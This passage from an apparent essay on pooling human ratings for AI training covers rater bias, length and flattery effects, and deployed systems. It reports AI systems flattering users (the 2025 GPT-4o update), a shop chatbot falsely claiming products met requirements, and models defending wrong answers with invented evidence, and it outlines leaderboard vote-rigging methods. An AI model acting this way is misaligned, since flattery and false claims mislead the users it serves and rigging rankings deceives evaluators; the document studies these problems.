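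In milder cases, a whole group rates more generously or uses a wider range of the scale, as individual raters do. But if a group takes "helpful" to mean something else altogether, shifting or rescaling its ratings won't correct the difference, and the average combines answers to two different questions. In the variance split, the difference still appears as a group × answer effect, as a difference in values would.

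Ali and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing everyone definitions. They defined helpfulness as the clarity, completeness and relevance of a response, and toxicity as rude, disrespectful or threatening language, or attacks on certain groups. Definitions narrow the range of meanings, but people can still differ over what counts as disrespect. A developer could test for such differences by comparing how ratings correlate within each group. If helpfulness correlates with completeness in one group and with emotional awareness in another, the groups are probably using "helpfulness" differently. Having everyone rate a few sample answers written to differ in only one respect would also help.

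Community Alignment asked people which answer they preferred. This avoids having to define "helpful", but it brings back the problems that come with choices.

### What disagreement does to the trained model

Ali and colleagues also used their ratings to train seven language models. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. So the choice of raters affects the model's behaviour, at least a little.

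It is harder to tell which models were better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, produced all of the scores, and it agreed with two human experts on 85 percent of a sample of 50 responses. If liberals and conservatives mean different things by emotional awareness, scores from a single judge will favour the models trained by the group whose meaning is closer to the one used in scoring.

The researchers then varied how they combined the ratings. Developers often replace raters' conflicting labels with the majority's before fitting a reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the implied voting rule from the Borda count to Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, majority voting did worse than keeping or averaging the ratings:

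| Labels used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement is information rather than noise, but averaging would beat a single rater's label even if all of the disagreement were noise. The poor result for full agreement can also be explained by a shortage of training data, since raters agreed on only about 15 percent of responses. The experiment gives good reason to use everybody's ratings, but it can't show why people disagreed. It also measured how far toxicity fell, not how closely the models matched what raters wanted on average, and a model could reduce toxicity further than most raters would like.

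### Who is missing

All of these datasets rely on people who sign up to rate things online, and the recruiters then filter them. PRISM required English. Ali and colleagues accepted only people with Prolific approval ratings above 95 percent, and removed about a quarter of those they recruited. Of the people who remained, 44 percent were 30 or younger and 4 percent were over 60. In DICES, 49 of the 104 raters belonged to Generation Z.

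Zhang and colleagues are unusually open about how hard it was to recruit a more representative sample. People over 55 had such trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In India, 69 percent of the raters were men. The instructions were in English even for people who rated in Hindi or Portuguese, which probably excluded many people with less schooling. In the American sample, 77 percent had at least a post-secondary degree. The researchers recruited a second wave to fill some of the gaps and selected 2,215 people whose age, sex and ethnicity roughly matched targets for each country, but they couldn't balance education as well.

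Balancing a sample corrects only for differences associated with the characteristics used to balance it. Since these characteristics seem to explain little of the variation in what people prefer, a sample can match the census while its members have unusual preferences. People who choose to compare chatbot answers may like thoroughness more than others of the same age, sex and ethnicity do, and very few of them are likely to have just received a bad diagnosis.

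Hiring more of the same people doesn't solve this. Suppose that, as before, some people prefer the blunt answer by five points and everyone else prefers the gentle one by one point. Suppose also that 10 percent of the population prefers the blunt answer, but 25 percent of the rater pool does. On average, the gentle answer is better by 0.4 points in the population, but the blunt answer is better by 0.5 points in the pool. With 100 raters from the pool, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.94 points. With 10,000 raters it is still 0.90, and the developer is now almost certain to choose the wrong answer.

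The money for the extra 9,900 raters would be better spent on recruiting people in another way, such as through hospitals or by post. If two pools' average ratings of the same answers clearly differ, at least one pool doesn't represent the population, which researchers couldn't detect by adding more people to a single pool.

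## Experiments that shift everyone's judgement

Agreement between raters can't reveal an error that they all share, and such an error can even make them agree more. If everybody overrates long answers, their ratings will rise and fall together with length, and the raters will look reliable. An experiment can expose the error. The researcher changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the instructions, for a random half of the raters. The two halves want the same things on average, so when they rate the same answer, apart from chance,

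difference in average report = difference in average error

Unlike asking the same person twice, this doesn't cancel an error that people repeat, as long as the change affects that error.

The method has limits. If one half gives an answer a 5 and the other a 6, at least one half is biased, but the ratings don't show which. A bias equally strong in both halves cancels out when they are compared. If the researcher changes the answer itself, for example by making it longer, the change may affect what the answer is really worth to people.

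### A larger sample and a worse choice

Suppose raters score a short and a long version of the gentle answer from 0 to 100. The short version has an average utility of 62 and the long one 60, but everyone overrates the long version by 5 points because it looks thorough, so the average reports converge to 62 and 65. The difference between a rater's two scores has a standard deviation of 30 points, which covers both private errors and differences in what people want. The table shows how often the developer picks the long version, which is worse.

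| Number of raters | No shared bias | Shared bias of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 62% |
| 100 | 25% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.9% |

With 1,000 raters, the developer sees the long version ahead by about 3 points with a standard error of about 1, and has no reason to doubt the result. The true gap is 2 points, so a bias of 1 point would have left the right version ahead.

### Length

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested how document length affects practising lawyers' judgements. They had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality, and the lawyers chose the better of two. Picking the longer document would have been right 99.3 percent of the time. The researchers then kept the better document in each pair and had the model write a new version of the worse one, still at the lower quality level but longer than the better document by roughly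 as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers came back to judge these pairs. Over 300 matched choices, the share favouring the better document fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

If each lawyer independently picks the better document 43.7 percent of the time, a majority of 101 lawyers will pick it only about 10 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never. This follows from Condorcet's theorem, which implies that larger groups do worse when each voter is right less than half the time. But the 43.7 percent figure comes from only 12 lawyers, so the true rate could be above one half.

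Yang and colleagues also estimated how much of the lawyers' original success came from length, assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. Of the 20.3 percentage points by which the lawyers had beaten chance, 13.3 were associated with length and 7.0 with everything else. On this estimate, the better document would win 57 percent of choices at equal length, and a majority of 101 lawyers would pick it about 92 percent of the time. The split is imprecise, and some of the 13.3 points may not be error, because a longer document may contain more useful analysis.

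To the extent that the lawyers' liking for length is error, it breaks the assumption that errors are unrelated to an option's quality, and the mean error for any single pair isn't zero. In the original pairs, the longer document was the better one, so the liking for length made the lawyers look more perceptive than they were. In the new pairs, the longer document was the worse one.

This happened even though the raters had a median of ten years in legal practice. In the original comparisons, lawyers with 20 or more years of practice picked the better document 56 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those with four to seven. The senior lawyers may have cared less about length, or they may have read less carefully. It's impossible to tell which from the original pairs, because the better document was almost always the longer one.

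Non-experimental studies in other settings provide similar evidence. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared features of AI answers with people's ratings and found that length had the strongest association. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which covers answers to clinical questions, the preferred answers were also longer, and higher preference scores were associated with worse quality on the criteria that matter for safety.

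### Confidence and flattery

People also use an answer's tone to judge whether it is correct. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested the effect of adding hedges to only the AI statements that were wrong. Acceptance of those statements fell from 59 to 34 percent, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. Relying on tone is sensible as long as tone matches accuracy. When the AI chose where to hedge, acceptance of the correct statements it hedged fell from 87 to 49 percent, although the overall differences in that condition weren't statistically significant. The same habit could make raters more likely to accept a confident falsehood, and many of them would then err in the same direction.

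The evidence on flattery is stronger. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a personal conflict in which most human judges had blamed the narrator, then read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or didn't. They answered as if they were the narrator, much as the raters in the diagnosis example judge as if they were the patient. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

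| Effect of the flattering AI (7-point scales) | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects barely changed when Cheng and colleagues controlled for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. So a developer couldn't remove the effect on ratings by balancing the sample, as they could if it came from a difference between groups. If the higher quality ratings are mistaken, the errors don't average to zero, and in the imagined conflicts they favoured the worse advice.

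People who prefer warm replies may not be mistaken. They get something from the warmth, and a developer who corrects for it may be overruling what they want. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives this view some support. After 500 people had tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them may therefore have known what they were choosing.

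People don't like every kind of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) links an excited tone to positive impressions but finds no such link for obsequiousness. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), replies usually seemed less warm once they became openly flattering.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same chatbot. In a separate test, a user kept pressing each version for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended with 81.9 percent of its answers correct, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary version and 8.7 percent for the most flattering. People's satisfaction with the accurate version was 0.47 to 0.64 points lower than with the other three on a five-point scale. The two flattering versions satisfied people no more than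 the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a great deal. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed agreement and tone together, so people may have disliked the accurate chatbot's manner rather than its disagreement.

A rating of a flattering answer probably reflects both enjoyment, which belongs in the person's utility, and a false belief about the advice, which doesn't. None of these experiments measures the two separately. An experiment could do so by letting people find out how the advice turned out and then asking them to rate the answer again.

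### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this with 200 people in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see the products' features and had to ask a chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everybody rated the chatbot again. Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. (A language model supplied the ratings for training, so real people took part only in the test.)

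| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings did badly because it told customers what they hoped to hear, for example that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

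If we treat the later rating as a chatbot's real value to people, the chatbot trained after outcomes was better by 1.06 points. But people at first overrated the other chatbot by 1.09 points and rated this one almost exactly right, so the worse chatbot led by 0.05 in the immediate ratings. With 100 people per chatbot, a lead of 0.05 could easily be chance. If the lead is real, it would be twice its standard error with about 3,200 people per chatbot, and the developer would confidently choose the chatbot that misleads customers.

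Here the error depends on the option's quality, because the false claims that made the chatbot worse also raised its ratings. Healthy raters judging how to break bad news have to predict how each answer would feel, so they are in a similar position to the shoppers before the outcome.

Later ratings can still be wrong. People may blame an adviser for bad luck, though that isn't a concern when the question is whether a television has 8K resolution. Asking patients months later would be slow, and illness may have changed what they want by then. Liang and colleagues' method simulates the outcome instead. The simulation may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by raising false hopes.

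### Instructions, order and tiredness

Researchers can also change how people rate the answers. This avoids the objection about real preferences, because the answers are the same in both conditions.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people learned the scoring rules of a delivery game and then chose between pairs of routes. One group of about 40 people saw how many points each route collected, another of similar size saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play, and a third saw neither number. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but people's choices moved towards whichever number they saw. Teaching people to calculate a number themselves, with ten people per group, had a similar effect. Such instruction can remove or create a shared error. Reward functions learned from people taught to judge shortfalls produced good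 play more often than those from an untrained group, but teaching people to count points led to comparatively poor results.

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). Before rating, 60 of them talked to a chatbot about their own experience of the topic and read a summary of what they had said. The other 44 rated the posts without doing either. The average harm rating was 3.12 in the chatbot group and 2.78 in the other group, and the chatbot group gave 25 of the 30 posts a higher rating.

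Agreement, already very low, fell at the same time, from 0.111 to 0.066 on Krippendorff's alpha. A developer who tracked only agreement would have seen the raters diverge but missed the rise of a third of a point in their average rating. Munir and colleagues take the fall in agreement as evidence that people weren't just giving the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. However, agreement could also have fallen if people were doing that but adjusted their ratings by different amounts.

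Both groups rated the same posts, so at least one group's errors probably don't average to zero. Reflection may have helped people notice real harm or made them too suspicious. Because most ratings rose together, the ranking of the posts may have changed little, but a rule that blocks every post rated above 3 would block more of them.

The layout of the questions can also change annotators' judgements. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators labelled 40.0 percent of tweets offensive when they answered two questions on one screen, and 33.8 percent in another arrangement.

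The evidence on fatigue is weaker. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators without a control group. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, mainly because of two annotators, and agreement dropped in the same late batches. The drop in agreement suggests that the extra errors were mostly private, in which case more raters would help. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that people under time pressure fall back on superficial features. If tired raters all fall back on length, their errors are no longer independent. A developer could check for this by having some raters judge an answer early in a shift and others judge the same answer late in one.

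### A proposed audit of raters' state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions may change what raters reward. Someone who has read about abuse and self-harm all day might start to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. The paper contains a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data. Its evidence of strain among workers comes mainly from content moderators, not from people who compare AI answers.

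The pilot would take 200 prompts, collect answers from three versions of one open model, and check whether software can reliably measure features such as how soon an answer offers comfort. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the pilot can't show whether raters' state caused any difference. Testing the most direct prediction, that the preference for comfort grows with exposure to distressing material, requires records that only AI companies and their contractors have.

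Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also work out how strain would shift the totals. Suppose that 20 percent of choices come from strained raters, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. The comforting answer's overall share then rises by

0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03

or 3 points, even if every rater errs independently. This is a failure of the mean-zero assumption. Correlation between raters who work in the same team would make the estimate less precise, but it wouldn't change the 3 points.

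### How training enlarges a small bias

Three points may seem too few to matter. Suppose people would otherwise split 50–50 between the comforting answer and a plainer one, and that the bias makes the split 53–47. With β = 1, the reward model scores the comforting answer ln(53/47), or about 0.12, higher. Let λ be the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour during training. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, the bias multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by

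e^(0.12/λ)

If the model originally gave both answers equally often, it now gives the comforting one 53 percent of the time with λ = 1, 77 percent with λ = 0.1, and 92 percent with λ = 0.05.

The same arithmetic would enlarge a genuine preference of 53 to 47. A bias is more dangerous when it favors something the model can add to any answer, because adding words or praise is easier than giving better advice. In the example with the short and long versions, suppose the long version has 200 extra words. If the same trends continue, an answer with 1,000 extra words would be 10 points worse than the short one but score 15 points higher. Unlike the optimizer's curse, this inflation doesn't shrink with more raters.

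Liang and colleagues observed such a divergence when training on immediate ratings, with simulated customers' satisfaction rising steadily as their true utility fell below zero. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data, and a 2025 study in which models learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. In the 2025 study, people approved of more answers after training, though hardly more were correct. Flattery also spread this way in a deployed system, with the 2025 GPT-4o update.

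The reward model can add a bias of its own. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and found that it gave eloquent text a bonus of 0.81 points over other text, compared with 2.09 for harmless text. Training on the raters' choices had reduced the eloquence bonus from 1.40. When the researchers rewrote answers in a more positive tone, the model's scores often matched the human choices less well.

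### Correcting for style

A developer can try to remove the effect of length by estimating how much each extra word adds to an answer's score and subtracting that amount. This requires length to vary separately from quality. The two almost never varied separately in the lawyers' original choices, so no statistical method could have separated their effects without further assumptions. Yang and colleagues needed new documents to do so, and still couldn't tell how much of the length effect was justified.

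If longer answers are partly better because they contain more, fully correcting for length removes real merit. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that weakened the link between reward and length but made the reward model less accurate overall. They also more than doubled its failures on prompts for which people wanted a long answer. The goal in *One Bias After Another* (2026) is narrower: length alone should never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. This is easy to test on mathematics problems, because a correct solution stays correct when padded. It is harder to test on answers to a frightened patient, because some of the extra words may help.

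Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, training pressure shifts to the remaining biases, so a model no longer rewarded for length may use more praise or a more confident tone. A developer would therefore have to repeat the experiments on the new model's answers, and could still miss features that nobody thought to vary. For example, the survey of people's priorities in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* didn't ask about length, the feature most strongly linked to their ratings.

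## What deployed systems show

Several large systems already combine reports from many people, and they rest on different assumptions about error in those reports. In 2025 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks AI models by visitors' votes. Community Notes, on the social network X, uses ratings to decide which explanatory notes to display under posts.

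| System | What people report | How the reports are combined | Assumption about error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | As one of several rewards in training | Mistaken thumbs favour no particular kind of answer |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers is better | One Bradley–Terry model for all voters | Disagreement is independent noise around one quality score per model |
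| Community Notes | How helpful a note is | A model of each rater's leniency and viewpoint | Whatever leniency and viewpoint don't explain is noise or the note's merit |

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the weights on those signals determine which answers it learns to prefer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

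Changing the weights alone can produce such a reversal. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on thumbs. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer loses by 0.4 points. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, it wins by 0.2. Users' feedback is the same in both cases, so collecting more of it wouldn't prevent the reversal.

People who give a thumbs-up are rating an answer addressed to them. Different things flatter different people, but if flattery raises ratings, as it did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the errors all favor flattering answers, and averaging the ratings doesn't remove them.

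OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, with positive results. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, so they probably shared the bias of the new training signal. The company's other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured flattery. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. There were far fewer testers than users, but the testers were judging the model's behaviour rather than reporting what they liked, so they were less likely to make the same mistake.

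It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part. A post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That explanation fits the simulated shop, where customers liked the misleading chatbot until they found out what they had bought.

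### A lead of two votes

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site then reveals the models' names. By May 2025, it had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models (LMArena, 2025).

The site fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to the votes. A gap of 400 points on the published scale means odds of about 10 to 1 that the higher-scored model wins a vote. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the published data don't identify voters, and that one person may have voted several times. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell which votes came from the same person or estimate how correlated voters' errors are.

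Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th.

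Surprising votes have the most influence in a Bradley–Terry fit, because a vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the gap between the result and the predicted probability. If a model is predicted to beat a weak opponent 95 percent of the time, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pulls it up.

This result is less serious than it sounds, because the top two models were practically tied. The dataset covers 64 models, so the average model took part in about 1,800 votes, and chance alone would typically change its number of wins by about 20. Two votes are well within that noise, so the data never supported ranking either model above the other. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that reversing three carefully chosen votes in the same dataset also changed the leader, while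 randomly chosen changes barely affected the overall ranking. They then used a stricter test, in which one model overtakes another only if their confidence intervals no longer overlap. Changing a ranking under this test took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets, though several rankings still failed with changes to no more than 5 percent of the votes.

MT-bench, a smaller set of comparisons, was more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes to change the leader. They suggest that expert raters and carefully designed questions may explain this stability. However, MT-bench has only six models, and a short list is likely to have wider gaps between neighbouring models.

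We can't tell whether the two decisive votes were mistakes. A language model classified them as atypical, but an atypical vote may come from someone with unusual preferences. Tamara Broderick, a senior author of the study, told MIT News that "We can never know what was in the user's mind" and that the voters may have misclicked, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

### Votes meant to help a model

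Companies gain from a high rank, so some votes may be deliberate misreports. Answers are anonymous to prevent this, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple word counts could identify a chosen model's answers with over 95 percent accuracy. In a simulation, an attacker who voted only when the target model appeared needed 696 votes to move it from second place to first. The attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast those votes, because the target usually wasn't one of the two models shown.

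An attacker can raise a model's rank with fewer votes by also voting on pairs that don't include it, because those votes change the scores of the model's rivals and opponents. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks on a record of 1.7 million votes and found that hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace this weakness to the Borda count, which the pooled model implicitly follows. They tested three kinds of manipulation on a public dataset of over 100,000 votes. Casting up to 10,000 strategic votes raised a target model by up to 20 places. Entering ten copies of a well-chosen other model raised the target by up to 15 places. The third method was to write prompts in a language the target handles unusually well. Combining the methods raised a model by up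 to 45 places.

The trick with copies requires no false votes. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer model B to model A and the other 45 prefer A. Someone enters a third model, C. The 55 rank the models B, A, C, and the 45 rank them A, C, B.

| | Wins against the other original model | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 100 | 145 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 110 |

A now leads, although everyone has voted sincerely and no one has changed their mind about A and B. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that the site reweights votes to keep its scores unbiased however often it samples each model. Reweighting can correct for how often pairs are compared, but not for this effect, which depends on which models are on the list.

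These attacks were all simulated. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes work on defences with the site's operators, who said in it that they weren't aware of any real attempts. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding logins and a test to tell people from bots. These measures make attacks harder, but they don't stop a real visitor from recognising a favourite model and voting for it.

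The operators have more strongly disputed another criticism, made in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which reported that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and could publish only the best score. One company tested 27. This is the optimizer's curse again, since the highest score is probably due partly to luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it vanishes as new votes come in. It adds that any company may run such tests, and that a claimed boost of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary variance. Arena now marks the scores of models it tested before release as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes.

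An 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 51.6 percent of votes against an equally good model, so the effect is small unless the top models are very close. The operators are right that fresh votes remove the effect of good luck on a version's score. But if a company picks the version that writes the longest or most flattering answers, new voters may like those features just as much, in which case fresh votes won't lower the score.

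### Notes that both sides find helpful

X shows a Community Note to the public if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, published the formula. The predicted rating of note n by user u is

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, and the current version counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. In the formula, μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is the user's leniency, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the user and the note. The algorithm infers viewpoints from the ratings alone, by finding the pattern of disagreement that explains them best. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's score. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the publication threshold as 0.40.

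For example, suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally lenient, and μ is 0.15. Without the real algorithm's penalties on large values, two notes would score as follows.

| | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Plain average | Note's viewpoint | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Note B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.45 |

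Only B passes the threshold, although A has the higher average. The score plus μ is the predicted rating from someone halfway between the camps, so both camps count equally, regardless of size.

This makes sense as a way to find accurate notes, because members of a political camp tend to share errors, and the algorithm discounts their agreement much as Embedded Voting does. But if the ratings express what people want, and the camps really make up 80 and 20 percent of the population, A pleases more people than B. The ratings also contain little information about how much a note matters to someone. So the score measures agreement across camps, which can differ greatly from average welfare.

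The penalties also affect where the middle lies. If we subtract 1 from every rater's viewpoint and add each note's viewpoint to its score, the predicted ratings stay the same, but A's score rises to 0.75 and B's stays at 0.45. Because both versions fit the ratings equally well, the algorithm chooses between them by penalising large values. It penalises scores and leniency five times as heavily as viewpoints, so it explains ratings by viewpoint where it can.

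The penalty also delays notes by holding down their scores until they have enough ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that it has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If real ratings average 0.6 above what leniency and viewpoint predict, a note needs about 18 of them to reach a score of 0.40. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) argue that notes are also delayed because the model, after accounting for viewpoint, gives every rater equal influence on a note's score, however good that rater's judgement is.

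The correction misses some errors. If both camps believe the same falsehood, the algorithm treats their agreement as evidence of the note's quality. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the main model also has only one viewpoint dimension, to avoid overfitting. Two people on opposite sides of that dimension may share another loyalty, such as to a football club, and the model would count their agreement about the club as agreement across camps. X runs additional models for particular topics and groups, which may catch some of these cases.

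Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter (now X), tested the system in randomised survey experiments. People who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were less likely to agree with the misleading claims in the posts. People across the political spectrum also found these notes more helpful than notes chosen by an earlier rule, which required 84 percent of ratings to be positive. On Twitter itself, people who saw the notes reshared the posts significantly less often. According to *Community Notes* (2025), other research suggests that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least in some domains, but the algorithm can't correct for posts that have no notes.

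Users have tried to manipulate the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes an account that asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate a note on one of its posts as unhelpful. The note earned helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day after being proposed. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change. The investigators found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X's defences include detecting groups of users who rate together and waiting for more ratings before a note's status becomes stable.

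In the example with two notes, each member of the smaller camp has four times as much influence as a member of the larger one. A manipulator could therefore gain influence by rating old notes as the smaller camp would, so that the system counts them as a member of that camp when they rate the note they want to affect.

### What the record of a deployed system leaves out

Nobody has measured average welfare for any of these systems. OpenAI withdrew its update because the model's behaviour conflicted with the company's standards, although users in the trial had liked it. Average welfare may have fallen, as the experiments on flattery suggest, but the company's account doesn't establish that. The studies of Chatbot Arena compare a disturbed ranking with the original, which measures how easily the ranking changes but not whether the original was right. If all the voters had the same bias, the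 ranking could be wrong even if it were stable.

Of the three systems, Community Notes has the best evidence, because researchers could compare its ratings with outside measures, such as what people believed after reading a note. But a change in beliefs or resharing is not the same as a change in average welfare. A similar check on an assistant that breaks bad news would randomly assign patients to receive one of two answers and follow up with them later. Researchers would learn more from this than from another million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

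### When exaggeration pays

Pivato's theorem requires errors to average to zero for every option. Deliberate exaggeration breaks this condition, because the direction of a person's error depends on what that person wants. In the earlier example, 600 people prefer the gentle answer by 1 point and 400 prefer the blunt one by 5. The true averages are 5.8 for the gentle answer and 7.2 for the blunt one. If everyone learns that the developer will use the average, and gives their favourite a 10 and the other answer a 0, the gentle answer wins by 6 to 4. The average error is +0.2 for the gentle answer and −3.2 for the blunt one. These errors would be the same with 600 million people and 400 million.

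People can also exaggerate their preferences when they choose between answers. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that someone with a mild preference sometimes picks the answer they like less, so if they always pick their favorite, their preference appears far stronger than it is. Paid raters who will never use the system have little reason to do this, but companies on a leaderboard and political groups on a social network have plenty of reason to.

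A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes Median-of-MLEs, an approximately strategyproof method by Kleine Buening and colleagues. It takes the median of maximum-likelihood estimates (MLEs) instead of pooling all the choices. In the example, if one of the 400 people reports a preference of 10 points instead of 5, the median doesn't move. But the median preference is 1 point in favour of the gentle answer, while the mean is 1.4 points in favour of the blunt one. The median protects against misreporting by ignoring how far people are from the middle, so it also discards information about strong preferences. If preferences are spread symmetrically, the mean and median coincide and this drawback is much smaller.

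Wojtowicz and colleagues study two rules that are fully strategyproof in their model, which assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. Under one rule, people vote separately on each question the AI system will face. They choose an answer but can't report how strongly they prefer it, so they can't exaggerate. When there are two answers and a simple majority decides, the gentle answer wins again.

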